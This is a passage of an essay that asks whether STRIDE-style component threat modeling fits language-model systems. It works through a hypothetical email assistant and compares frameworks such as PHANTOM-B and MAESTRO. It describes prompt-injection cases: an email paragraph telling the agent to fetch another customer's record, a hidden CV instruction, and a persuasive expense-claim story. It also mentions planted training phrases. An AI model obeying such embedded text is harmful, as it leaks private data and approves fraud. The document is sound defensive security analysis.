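# Does Component-Based Threat Modeling Suit Language Models?

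## How component-based threat modeling works, and what a language model is

Threat modeling means examining a system's design for ways an attacker could misuse it, preferably while the design is still easy to change. In the component-based form, analysts divide the system into parts and the data flows between them, work out what could go wrong at each, and rate each problem by likelihood and impact. Microsoft has had a documented method of this kind since 1999, when its employees Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote the internal paper "The threats to our products". The company later built the method into its Security Development Lifecycle, the set of processes it applies to any product with significant security or privacy risks. Adam Shostack recounts this history in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), which he wrote while in charge of the method there.

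Shostack has since reduced threat modeling to four questions, whose wording he settled between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?", which a team usually answers by drawing the system. The team then asks "What can go wrong?" to find threats, and "What are we going to do about it?" to decide whether to mitigate each threat, eliminate it, transfer the risk to someone else or accept it. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers whether a diagram exists, whether someone filed a ticket for each problem, and whether the people involved would do it again. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he points out that the questions are not specific to any technology and could even be used for crossing a busy street. So if a particular checklist fails on a language model, that is a problem with one way of answering "What can go wrong?", and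 the four questions may well still apply.

### Drawing the system

The team usually draws a data-flow diagram, which has four types of element. External entities are the people and systems outside the team's control. Processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest in files or databases, and data flows are the arrows along which information moves between the others. Microsoft added the trust boundary, a dotted line drawn wherever the two sides operate at different privilege levels. *Threat Modeling*, a November 2006 magazine article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives a short definition of the boundary: "You don't trust what's on the other side." The article applies the method to a made-up company called Fabrikam.

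Fabrikam wants to collect accounting files from its sales force and turn them into weekly reports. In the first diagram, data flows into an analysis database and never comes out, which suggests the designer forgot the people who read the reports. The diagram also shows the programs on the salespeople's laptops in some detail. The revised diagram replaces those programs with external entities, because an attacker who controls a laptop need not use Fabrikam's software or follow its protocol. Much of the analysis happens in this redrawing, before anyone consults a checklist. Microsoft's real diagrams were larger than Fabrikam's. In 2008, Shostack gave their typical range as 10 to 150 elements.

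### Going through the parts with STRIDE

The analyst checks each element of the diagram against STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six threat types. Each type is the loss of a property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Property lost | Where analysts look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passes for another user or program | Authentication | Processes, external entities |
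| Tampering | Alters data or code without permission | Integrity | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Does something and can later deny it | Non-repudiation | Processes, external entities, stores that hold logs |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data meant for others | Confidentiality | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable to its users | Availability | Processes, data flows, data stores |
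| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that the system denies them | Authorization | Processes |

Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard at Microsoft reviewed publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and the company's own security cases, and the last column reflects which threats tended to turn up at each type of element. Shostack described this mapping as focused on the issues for which Microsoft issues updates. He did not claim that it holds universally, and he expected other organizations to extend or replace it. The checklist therefore summarizes how ordinary software at one large vendor had failed up to the mid-2000s.

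For each pairing of element and threat, the analyst can consult a threat tree, a branching list of known ways to carry out that threat, which ends in concrete questions. One of these, for tampering with a data flow, concerns defenses against replay, in which an attacker sends a valid message a second time. When Hernan and colleagues applied it to the flow from the salespeople to Fabrikam, they found an attack their analysis had missed until then, in which a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii submits the same sales twice. It helps that such a question has a definite answer. An engineer can read the design and find out whether the server rejects a file it has seen before.

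In one variant, analysts examine each interaction between elements instead of each element alone. This variant has a larger mapping table, and Shostack himself has called it too complex to use without a reference chart. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports that an earlier experiment found a significant difference between the variants in recall (the share of real threats that analysts report), but not in precision (the share of reported threats that are real) or productivity.

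After finding threats, teams rank them by a risk value that combines impact and likelihood, and they discard many at the bottom of the list, according to *Finding Security Threats That Matter* by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues. A flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random might be irrelevant in ordinary engineering, but Hernan and colleagues warn that an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it. An analyst's estimate of likelihood is therefore mostly a judgment about how hard the attack is and who would bother to try it. Microsoft tried to put numbers on such judgments with a scoring scheme called DREAD, which Shostack (2008) dates to 2002 in a conference talk. He criticized DREAD for adding numbers without defining their scales, which made the assessment look like a calculation when it wasn't one.

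### Weaknesses known before language models

Hernan and colleagues, early advocates of the method, wrote that in nearly every case their teams had found a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. They acknowledged in the same article that there was no established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen later tested STRIDE by having 57 master's students apply it over three years to a digital publishing system modeled on a real one. In the first two years, ten teams spent about 25 hours each and on average found 21 valid threats, overlooked 39 and reported 5 that were wrong. Across the whole study, the students missed 64 to 69 percent of the threats, and 19 to 24 percent of those they reported were incorrect. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats.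 The researchers estimated that an exhaustive analysis could produce up to 214 threats on average for diagrams averaging only 14 elements, a number they thought might be unmanageable.

These were students, though with more training than the two hours that Shostack thought typical at Microsoft, and they all worked on one system. For language models, the way the researchers counted matters more. They counted a threat as overlooked only if it was an applicable entry in the published threat trees that a team had failed to report. The figures therefore show how badly people work through the trees, not how many threats the trees leave out. Another finding favors the method. Before the analysis, the third-year teams had assumed that some form of login existed, although the assignment told them to specify it. Afterwards they wrote requirements for credentials, session timeouts and monitoring of login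 attempts.

Teams can partly remedy the length of the lists by first marking the valuable assets and then analyzing only the paths those assets travel. Tuma and colleagues compared this version of STRIDE with the ordinary one in a study of fifteen practitioners at two automotive organizations. Both versions yielded about the same number of threats in a given time, but the teams that started from the assets found twice as many high-priority ones.

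Two other weaknesses concern what an analyst looks at rather than how long the analysis takes. First, Hernan and colleagues conceded that they could not show that components individually safe from spoofing stay safe when combined into a system, and that threats often appear only at that point. Shostack's 2024 paper acknowledges the same worry, and adds that the larger the view a team takes, the smaller the share of its findings it can act on. Second, Beyer (2026), who has a reason to press the point because he is presenting a rival method, complains in *TRACE* that the STRIDE categories do not register who the actor is or whether the action was authorized. Elevation of privilege does concern authorization, but it covers people who get around a permission check. It fits poorly where every check passes and the result is still harmful, as when a legitimate administrator does something ruinous.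 An assistant built on a language model can end up in that administrator's position.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. From the whole sequence, the model computes how likely each token it knows is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The software can always pick the most probable token, but it often uses sampling instead, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same input can produce different replies.

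The company that deploys the model writes standing instructions, such as to be polite and to discuss only the customer's own account. The software puts these into the same sequence of tokens as the customer's message and any documents the model has to work on. Markers separate the sources, and developers train models to give the company's instructions precedence. But the markers are also tokens, and the precedence is a learned tendency that no rule in the code enforces.

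This makes prompt injection possible. The term means text that a model receives as content to process but follows as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into a chat, and indirect when it arrives in a document, an email or a web page. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, a short guide with its own checklist for language models, traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command into a form field, such as the one for a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no separate channel for data. Shostack concludes that prompt injection is currently unsolvable. He does not prove this judgment, which concerns models as people build them in 2026, but few would dispute the premise that everything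 arrives as tokens.

His example is an expense claim that includes a story about the claimant's grandmother, who always found it better to approve the odd expense outside the policy than to flag it for management. If a language model processes the claims and nothing else checks them, he expects it to approve a stay at the Ritz. The story makes approval a more natural continuation of the text without including any commands, so a filter that looks for commands would have little to detect.

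How much harm an injection can do depends on what the model's output can trigger. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions. The model still produces only tokens. Some of these tokens form a request, in an agreed format, that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary code around the model reads the request and runs the tool.

### The email assistant

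Suppose a company sets up an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up customer records, and sends replies. An attacker, who may be a genuine customer, writes to ask about a late delivery. Further down the email, a paragraph addressed to the agent tells it to fetch the record of another customer, identified by name, and include it in the reply.

Systems roughly like this are in use. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one at a small company that processes customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports for them. That system is more complex than the assistant here. Its diagram has 10 processes, 3 of which use language models, along with 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

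The diagram has one external entity, the person who writes the email, because the company can't tell a customer from an attacker when an email arrives. The four processes are a controlling program in ordinary code, the language model, a lookup tool and a mail-sending tool. Two data stores hold the customer records and a log. The email flows from its writer to the controlling program, which combines it with the company's instructions into one block of text and passes that to the model. The model's output flows back to the program. If the output contains a request for the lookup tool, the program runs the tool and gives the model the record it found. Once the output contains a reply, the program passes the reply to the mail-sending tool, which sends it to the writer's address.

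One trust boundary separates the company from the internet, and both the email and the reply cross it. Another surrounds the customer records, which only the lookup tool has permission to read. Most practitioners would put the model inside the company's boundary with the other processes, because the company chose it and runs it on its own account. But the model would fit Shostack's 2008 definition of an external entity, something outside your control, about as well. If the model is drawn inside the company's boundary, the attacker's paragraph crosses that boundary once, as part of an ordinary email, and then travels inside the company in the same block of text as the company's own instructions.

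A practitioner might start STRIDE with the mail-sending tool. Under spoofing, another program on the company's network could pose as the assistant and call the tool, so the tool should require a credential. Under tampering, someone could change the address or text on its way to the tool, and encrypting the connection prevents this. For repudiation, a log entry should link every reply to the email that caused it. Under denial of service, a flood of incoming emails could use up the tool's sending quota, so there should be a limit per sender. Under elevation of privilege, the practitioner checks that only those with the right to send mail in the company's name can get the tool to do it. Information disclosure is harder to deal with, because the tool sends whatever text it receives. The practitioner can still specify exactly what the tool does, which is to send a given text to a given address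 once if the credential is valid, and a tester can then try to make it do anything else.

The checklist also produces an entry for the language model in every row. Spoofing covers an email made to look as if it came from the company's IT department. Tampering fits only loosely, since the attacker changes what the model works from without altering anybody's data. For repudiation, the log can store the model's inputs and outputs but not the reason for an output. Denial of service covers a very long attachment that could tie up computing time. Information disclosure covers a reply that includes the other customer's record or the company's instructions. Elevation of privilege covers a writer who is entitled to see one record but gains the use of an assistant that can look up all of them.

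The practitioner has now found the attack twice, so the checklist did not miss it. The difficulty comes at the next step, the threat tree. For an ordinary process, the tree would contain a question with a definite answer. For the model, the question is whether it will follow an instruction that it finds in an email, and it will follow some and ignore others, depending on the wording, the rest of the email and, with sampling, chance. The old advice to accept only the input that a program expects does not solve this either. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's machine-learning supplement to its threat modeling method, told reviewers to ask whether the team had defined a well-formed input for its model. A team whose system sorts photographs of a fixed size can at least begin to define one. For an assistant that answers customers,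 any email a customer might write is well-formed, and so is the attacker's email.

Component-based threat modeling depends on someone being able to say what each part does when an attacker reaches it. For the mail-sending tool, one sentence is enough. Nobody can list everything the language model might do, because nobody wrote down what it should do with every text it might receive, and testing it on some texts shows little about how it will handle others. The debate is over whether the method still works when the diagram includes a part whose possible behaviors nobody can list.

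## Deterministic, predictable and specifiable behavior

Much of the debate over component-based threat modeling for language models uses "predictable" in two senses. The usual argument against the method is that it needs parts whose behavior an analyst can predict, and a language model's behavior is unpredictable, so the method does not fit a system that contains one. This argument works only if "predictable" means the same thing in both premises.

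Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, from February 2026, gives a fairly careful version of the argument, and it comes from the company that developed the method. Traditional threat modeling, on this account, evolved around deterministic software, with known code paths, predictable inputs and outputs, and relatively stable ways of failing. AI systems break many of those assumptions because of three characteristics:

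- Nondeterminism, because the same input can produce different outputs. Analysts have to consider a range of behavior that includes rare but severe failures.
- Instruction-following bias, because developers optimize models to be helpful and compliant. This makes prompt injection easier when instructions and data share one input.
- Expansion through tools and memory, because an agent can call other programs, store information and start workflows by itself. A failure in one part can then quickly cause failures in others.

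Only nondeterminism concerns whether the same input gives the same output. A model that always answered the same email the same way would be just as compliant and could have just as many tools. Microsoft nevertheless describes residual risk as an expected property of nondeterminism, and says traditional threat modeling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. That is inaccurate about the older method, which always let teams answer "What are we going to do about it?" by accepting a risk.

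The company advises adapting threat modeling, and even the blunter critics tend to favor adaptation too. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) argues that traditional methods target deterministic systems and fail on AI because it is probabilistic, but its own framework is an adaptation of STRIDE.

### Four properties

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine blames "non-deterministic natural language inputs" for breaking traditional threat modeling. Dandy's *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, written for Shostack's consulting firm, defends the method but also calls the inputs non-deterministic. Determinism describes how a component's outputs depend on its inputs, so calling an input non-deterministic makes little sense if taken literally. Both writers probably mean that nobody can list the inputs in advance, which is a different problem.

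People confuse at least four properties in this way. A part is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. It is predictable if someone can say, before running it, what it will do with a given input, or at least put reliable limits on what it might do. It is specifiable if someone can state its correct behavior for every input, so that a tester would recognize a departure. Its inputs are enumerable if someone can list them, or sort them into a manageable number of classes whose members the part handles the same way.

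Without the clause about classes, almost nothing would meet the last definition. The mail-sending tool in the email assistant accepts any text, so nobody could list all its inputs. But it handles every text the same way, so a tester needs only a few classes, such as a valid or an invalid credential and a real or a malformed address. A language model's possible inputs are also too numerous to list. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of only 20 tokens. However, nobody knows how to sort these sequences into classes that the model treats alike, since changing one word may or may not change the reply.

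The four properties come apart in some awkward cases.

| Part | Deterministic | Predictable | Specifiable | Enumerable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-sending tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in classes |
| Randomized encryption | No | Yes, within a calculated bound | Yes | Yes, in classes |
| Server with a timing flaw | No | Roughly, by experiment | Yes | Yes, if timing counts as an input |
| Language model with sampling | No | Only on texts like those tested | No | No |
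| Language model without sampling, arithmetic held fixed | Yes | Only on texts like those tested | No | No |
| Human clerk | No | Only roughly | No | No |

### Chance in ordinary security

Many encryption schemes mix a fresh random value into each message, so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results and an eavesdropper can't tell that someone repeated a message. Designers can still state exactly what the scheme should do. Anyone with the key can recover the text, and anyone without it learns nothing except roughly how long the text is. Designers then prove that an attacker who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If the problem really is hard, the proof covers every attacker with limited computing power, including those whose methods nobody has thought of yet. An attacker could also try to guess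 the key, but a billion guesses a second for a century would have a chance of about one in 10²⁰ of finding a random 128-bit key.

A success rate that testers measure on a language model is a much weaker thing, because it covers only the attempts they made.

Exploits that succeed only sometimes also existed before language models. Openwall (2024) published an advisory on a flaw in the server program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. The flaw is a race condition, which appears only when two events coincide in the wrong way. The attacker interrupts the program in the middle of a memory operation, which leaves its memory records inconsistent, and exploits the inconsistency during the next such operation. Hitting the right moment took about 10,000 tries on average, or three to four hours, because the server accepted 100 connections every two minutes. The attacker also had to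 guess where the operating system had loaded a library, and guessed right only half the time, so gaining full control took six to eight hours. These figures come from virtual machines on a mostly stable network, and the researchers described the work as still in progress.

The guess was necessary because of address randomization, a defense that places parts of a program at random locations in memory so that attackers don't know where they are. This defense also relies on chance, and it can be weak. Shacham, Page and colleagues found that on 32-bit machines, where few bits are available for the random choice, their attack got past it in 216 seconds on average. But engineers can calculate how much protection it gives from the number of possible locations, and they can increase that protection by using more bits.

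Component-based threat modeling handled both examples without special difficulty. The login server's correct behavior is clear enough that giving a stranger control is obviously a failure, however rarely it happens, and programmers who understand the race condition can remove its cause. Repeated attempts against the server raise the attacker's overall chance of success, as they do against a language model.

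### Why a model varies without sampling

If the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, the same prompt should give the same reply, but on commercial services it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

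A model computes each token's score from many such sums. To save time, the server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits the sums among the chip's cores, and therefore the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a customer's reply can change with the load on the server, which the customer can't see. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against what had been the more common explanation, that the cores finish their work in a random order.

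Running a text in a batch changes a model's token scores only slightly, which matters only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small model make 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text on its own and then with 32 texts in a batch. The preferred token changed 62 times, or 0.19 percent of the time. All 62 changes were among the 4.3 percent of choices where the top two scores were closest. Running the texts on their own a second time changed nothing. They therefore describe the variation as a small set of arithmetic paths, which is a better description than noise.

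One changed token can still redirect everything that comes after it. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times without sampling and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". If an injected instruction and the company's own instructions were about equally strong, the number of other customers writing at that moment could likewise affect whether the assistant obeyed the attacker.

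Engineers can remove this variation, but the fixes take more time, memory or computation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the rewritten calculations, after some optimization. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens when they stored the numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact reproducibility as a solvable engineering problem.

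A company that deploys an assistant may not have these options if it rents the model. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the sampling settings, so customers can't switch sampling off. Agents' behavior also varies for reasons unrelated to the model's arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal show that the model's step is a deterministic function of the weights, input text, decoding procedure, random numbers and numerical environment. But fixing the random numbers does not stop a database record from changing between two runs, or a tool from timing out.

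Suppose the company nevertheless gets an email assistant that always gives the same answer to the same email and customer records. Its log becomes more useful because investigators can rerun an email to see what happened. Debugging also gets easier, and Shostack mentions the difficulty of reproducing the same tokens as an obstacle to it. But if the attacker's paragraph works on this assistant, it works every time, and an attacker whose paragraph fails can reword it and try again. The practitioner still can't tell which wordings will work without trying them.

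### Which missing property does the damage

A company could employ a clerk to do the assistant's job. Nobody writes down the correct response to every letter a clerk might open, and a good con artist can talk a clerk into sending out someone else's record. Companies manage these risks by limiting what one clerk can approve, requiring a second person to approve large payments, and keeping records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, lists the "human weak link" among the established principles of security. Users approve permission prompts they don't understand and administrators set rules too loosely, so designers have to plan for both mistakes.

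The clerk is the closest match to the model in the table, but the clerk has some advantages. A clerk who receives the same strange request in forty different wordings will probably become suspicious, and may lose their job for giving in. An assistant that starts afresh with each email has no memory of the other thirty-nine. Companies that use the same model also have much the same assistant, so a wording that works at one company may well work at others.

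The model and the clerk differ from the other parts in that nobody can state their correct behavior for every input. Lack of determinism does little harm by itself, since encryption is secure without it and a deterministic model remains open to the attack. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the problem either, because the mail-sending tool accepts any text and still works correctly.

The email assistant can't just follow a rule to ignore any instructions in an email, because customers write to give it instructions, such as to resend an invoice or use a new address. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about agents in general. An agent has to pick up new instructions while it works, for example from a tool's documentation, and whether a new instruction is legitimate depends on where it came from and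 how much it changes the task.

They add that the task may not exist yet when the team does its analysis. In their example, a user tells an agent that controls a web browser to open issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and comment that the job is done. On GitLab, the agent should only be able to open that issue and write in the comment box. Nobody can write this rule until the user has typed the request, and the rule has to change if the user then asks for a summary of the issue.

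A team can state some requirements exactly, so the lack of a specification only partly explains the difficulty. For example, the assistant must never send one customer's record to another customer. This applies to every email, and anyone who sees a violation can recognize it. The difficulty here is prediction, because nothing about how the model works allows an analyst to conclude that it will meet the requirement on untested emails. The team therefore often can't say what the assistant should do, and even when it can, it can't tell whether the model will comply. Nondeterminism makes prediction somewhat harder, because a model that passes a test once may still fail on the same email later.

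Christodorescu and colleagues themselves put more weight on randomness. They are concerned with the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that its security depends on. One such part is the NX bit, a hardware setting that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs anything stored there. They ask the reader to imagine a defense built on an NX bit that works only with some probability. A model that refuses unauthorized access 99 percent of the time still allows it 1 percent of the time, which an attacker can exploit.

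That is a fair objection to relying on the model as a guard, but address randomization also fails some of the time. Engineers use it anyway because they can calculate the odds and, as long as the addresses stay secret, an attacker can't improve the odds of a single guess through skill. The other two reasons are stronger, and neither has much to do with chance. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, and attackers can search efficiently for harmless-looking inputs that make it break the policy. The 99 percent figure could therefore hold for ordinary inputs and be a poor guide to how the model handles the inputs an attacker would choose.

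### The comparison with SQL injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains what is missing by comparing the two attacks. David C, a technical director at the centre, wrote it after noticing that many security professionals with web application experience assumed the two were conceptually similar. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The system then treats data as an instruction, as in SQL injection.

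Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database can enforce the distinction between them. A language model has no such distinction to enforce because, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. He regards all of these as attempts to lay a distinction over a technology that doesn't have one. These measures can make an attack harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterized queries mitigate SQL injection.

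A reviewer can check for SQL injection by confirming in the code that every query that includes a user's input is parameterized, without knowing what attackers will type. No equivalent check on a language model covers all inputs at once. So the team can find the threat and write it down as usual, but it can't close the entry by confirming that a standard fix is in place. David C's reasoning doesn't depend on randomness, so it would apply equally to a model that always gave the same reply to the same input.

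His claim that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated is a cautiously worded judgment about how current models work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Someone might yet build a model with a separate channel for data, but that might not be enough. Shostack's expense claim about the grandmother is all data, and the model's job is to weigh that data, so the claim could succeed even if the model separated instructions from data perfectly. In this respect, the comparison with SQL injection may make the problem look easier than it is.

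### Parts that nobody ever specified

Component-based threat modeling depends less on predictable parts than it seems to. Threat models have always included users and outside services whose behavior nobody specified, and data-flow diagrams represent them as external entities. The salespeople's laptops at Fabrikam were one example. Shostack sees no need to extend ordinary data-flow diagrams for language models. Dandy takes the same side, although she concedes that nobody can threat model a language model in the same way as a traditional database. Her post also advertises the firm's book on the method.

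Operating systems are a more technical precedent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a process, a running program that the operating system treats as untrusted. The operating system's core has to handle any request safely, even from a hostile program, so its designers don't need to predict what a program will request.

This reply shows that an analyst can include a part without predicting its behavior, provided that a part whose behavior can be specified checks what it sends. Fabrikam's analysts needed to know only how the server would handle whatever a salesperson submitted.

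But those unpredictable parts were usually outside the trust boundary, where the method already calls for suspicion. Parts inside it can get much less scrutiny. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries, one of them for interaction with the model. The analysts treated flows that cross a boundary as potential attack paths, and assumed that flows within one were secure because the parts there trust each other.

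If the practitioner applied that rule to the email assistant and drew the model inside the company's boundary, they would wrongly assume that the model's request for the other customer's record is secure, because it travels to the controlling program and on to the lookup tool without leaving the company. Microsoft advises teams to treat the place where software assembles the prompt as a separate security boundary. This would put a boundary where the attacker's paragraph joins the company's instructions, but the system would still need a check there, and that check would have to let the email through for the assistant to do its job.

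Moving the model outside the boundary also leaves a problem, because the model has more access than a customer. The lookup tool can refuse a customer who directly requests someone else's record, since the customer has no right to it. But the model calls the tool with the company's permission to read every record, and the request doesn't show whether a legitimate email or an attacker's text prompted it. An external entity with that much access would be very unusual. The nearest precedent is an employee with broad access, such as the administrator in Beyer's complaint about STRIDE.

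## Whether dividing a system into components finds the threats

Practitioners disagree about whether dividing a system into parts helps a team notice what could go wrong. Shostack would keep the ordinary diagram and STRIDE, and add a second checklist for the parts that use a model. Others have built new methods that divide AI systems differently, including one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance. Some safety engineers doubt that the parts are the right place to start, because a system can cause harm while every part does its job. They start with the losses that the whole system must avoid and work back from there.

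### A second checklist for the model

Shostack's example is a product with a front end and a language model. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, come from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He draws the system as an ordinary data-flow diagram, which he thinks can also include the servers that connect models to tools. The analyst applies STRIDE to the whole diagram, then also checks the front end and the model against PHANTOM-B, whose letters stand for eight threats.

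| Threat | What it covers | How it might appear in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model follows text it should only process | A paragraph in an email requests another customer's record |
| Hallucination | Output conflicts with facts, arithmetic or common sense | A reply invents a delivery date |
| Anthropomorphization | People treat the model as a thinking being | The company expects "never reveal records" to work as it would on an employee |
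| Non-explainability | Nobody can give the reason for an output | The company can't tell a customer why the assistant refused a request |
| Training issues | Bad training data, accidental or planted | A planted phrase changes how the model replies |
| Over-reliance | People accept output because checking it costs time or money | Nobody reads the replies before they go out |
| Missing security engineering | Developers skip ordinary protections | The mail-sending tool accepts requests without a credential |
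| Biases | Output treats groups of people differently | Customers with some surnames get less helpful replies |

Shostack wants analysts to use these as starting points rather than categories. For example, an analyst starts by asking how someone could inject a prompt, and works toward a particular attack. He accepts that a threat found in another way may be hard to fit under a heading. The list is for companies that use a model, so it leaves out threats to those who train one. It also leaves out defenses, because he thinks they change faster than the threats do.

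Some of the eight are mistakes by people, such as the company's over-reliance on a model or anthropomorphization of it. Shostack has analysts look for both at each model in the diagram, although neither belongs to any one part or flow. He tells of a student on one of his firm's courses who called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good", even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

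Shostack's paper reports no trial of PHANTOM-B. He rates it as taking little effort to learn and use, and rates the Cloud Security Alliance's method as taking very high effort to learn because it does not follow his four questions. These ratings are weak evidence, since he is comparing his own tool with a rival's. Novack, from Shostack's firm, raises a different doubt in *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, which announces a course teaching practitioners why threats to AI systems exist, on the ground that lists of threats go out of date quickly. Shostack partly agrees, since he describes PHANTOM-B as deeply influenced by how people build and deploy systems in 2026.

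In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) keep the data-flow diagram and all of STRIDE, and add only one category, for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. They then had AI models read the diagrams and list the threats, after training and testing the models on about 1,200 diagrams that software had generated with the threats already marked. At best, the tests show that a model can learn to reproduce such marks, but they can't show whether the new category catches threats that analysts of a real system would otherwise miss.

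### New ways to divide the system

Huang (2025), who created the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO method, writes in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE is a good starting point but does not cover attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data. He also says it struggles with agents that act on their own and does not explicitly consider interactions between agents. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers. From bottom to top, they are the model, its data, the software framework around the agent, the infrastructure that runs it, monitoring and evaluation, security and compliance, and the marketplace of applications where users meet agents.

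Each layer has its own list of threats, about 50 in all. Many would be familiar to a STRIDE analyst, and denial of service appears in four layers. After going through the lists, the analyst looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to put false data into the agent's data store. The model then learns from the false data in its next update.

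MAESTRO is still a component-based method, but with different components. Its users start by breaking the system into components, and later rate each threat by likelihood and impact. For the email assistant, they would put the model in the bottom layer, the customer records in the data layer, and the customer-facing assistant in the top layer. The attack would fit a top-layer entry about manipulating agents into misusing their tools. Huang also names prompt injection as the threat to agents that hold open-ended conversations, and recommends input validation and safety filters. Validation would do little to stop the attacker's email, because it is well-formed.

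In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent they had built, showing that a team can carry out the method on a working system. Their work does not show whether the seven layers helped them find anything that a STRIDE analysis with a few added entries would have missed. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) report a more basic problem, which is that threat models have not caught up with the agents developers already have in production. They say lack of knowledge is not the cause.

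Bishop Fox, a security firm, makes a sharper objection to STRIDE in its post *Taking Maestro in Stride*. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, so an analyst who looks up threats by element type doesn't know which type to use. Much of this difficulty disappears if the analyst draws the agent as several elements, such as the email assistant's model, controlling program and log. The agent's role as an actor remains difficult, because it may be a trusted insider to one process and a possible attacker to another. Bishop Fox recommends using STRIDE and MAESTRO together.

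In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) divide the system into eight types of asset that an attacker might want to affect: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings for the model and its training), validation criteria, and validation results. They also list nine capabilities an attacker might gain over an asset: four degrees of reading it, four degrees of changing it, and withholding it from others. One degree of changing, "contribute", means adding data to an asset without being able to read it. They consider this capability unusually common and damaging in AI systems, and identify it as the one behind prompt injection.

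In the email assistant, the attacker can change every word of the email but can't read the company's instructions. The attacker can therefore add to the combined text that reaches the model but can't control all of it. That is enough to influence the model's output, which is also the input to the lookup tool. If the tool then returns the other customer's record and the model puts it in the reply, the attacker can now read part of the customer records. An analyst can follow this chain from part to part, but listing the threats for each part does not encourage it.

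The researchers contrast their approach with catalogs of attacks such as MITRE's ATLAS, where a defender checks whether each step of an attack would work on the product and repeats this for every new attack. With their approach, the defender records once what each vulnerability lets an attacker do to each asset, and can then look up any attack that needs those capabilities. The defender can also record assumptions about a rented model that the company can't inspect. But "influence" covers everything from a slight change of tone to complete control, so the record shows that a path exists without showing how easily an attacker can use it.

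### Three methods on one company's email system

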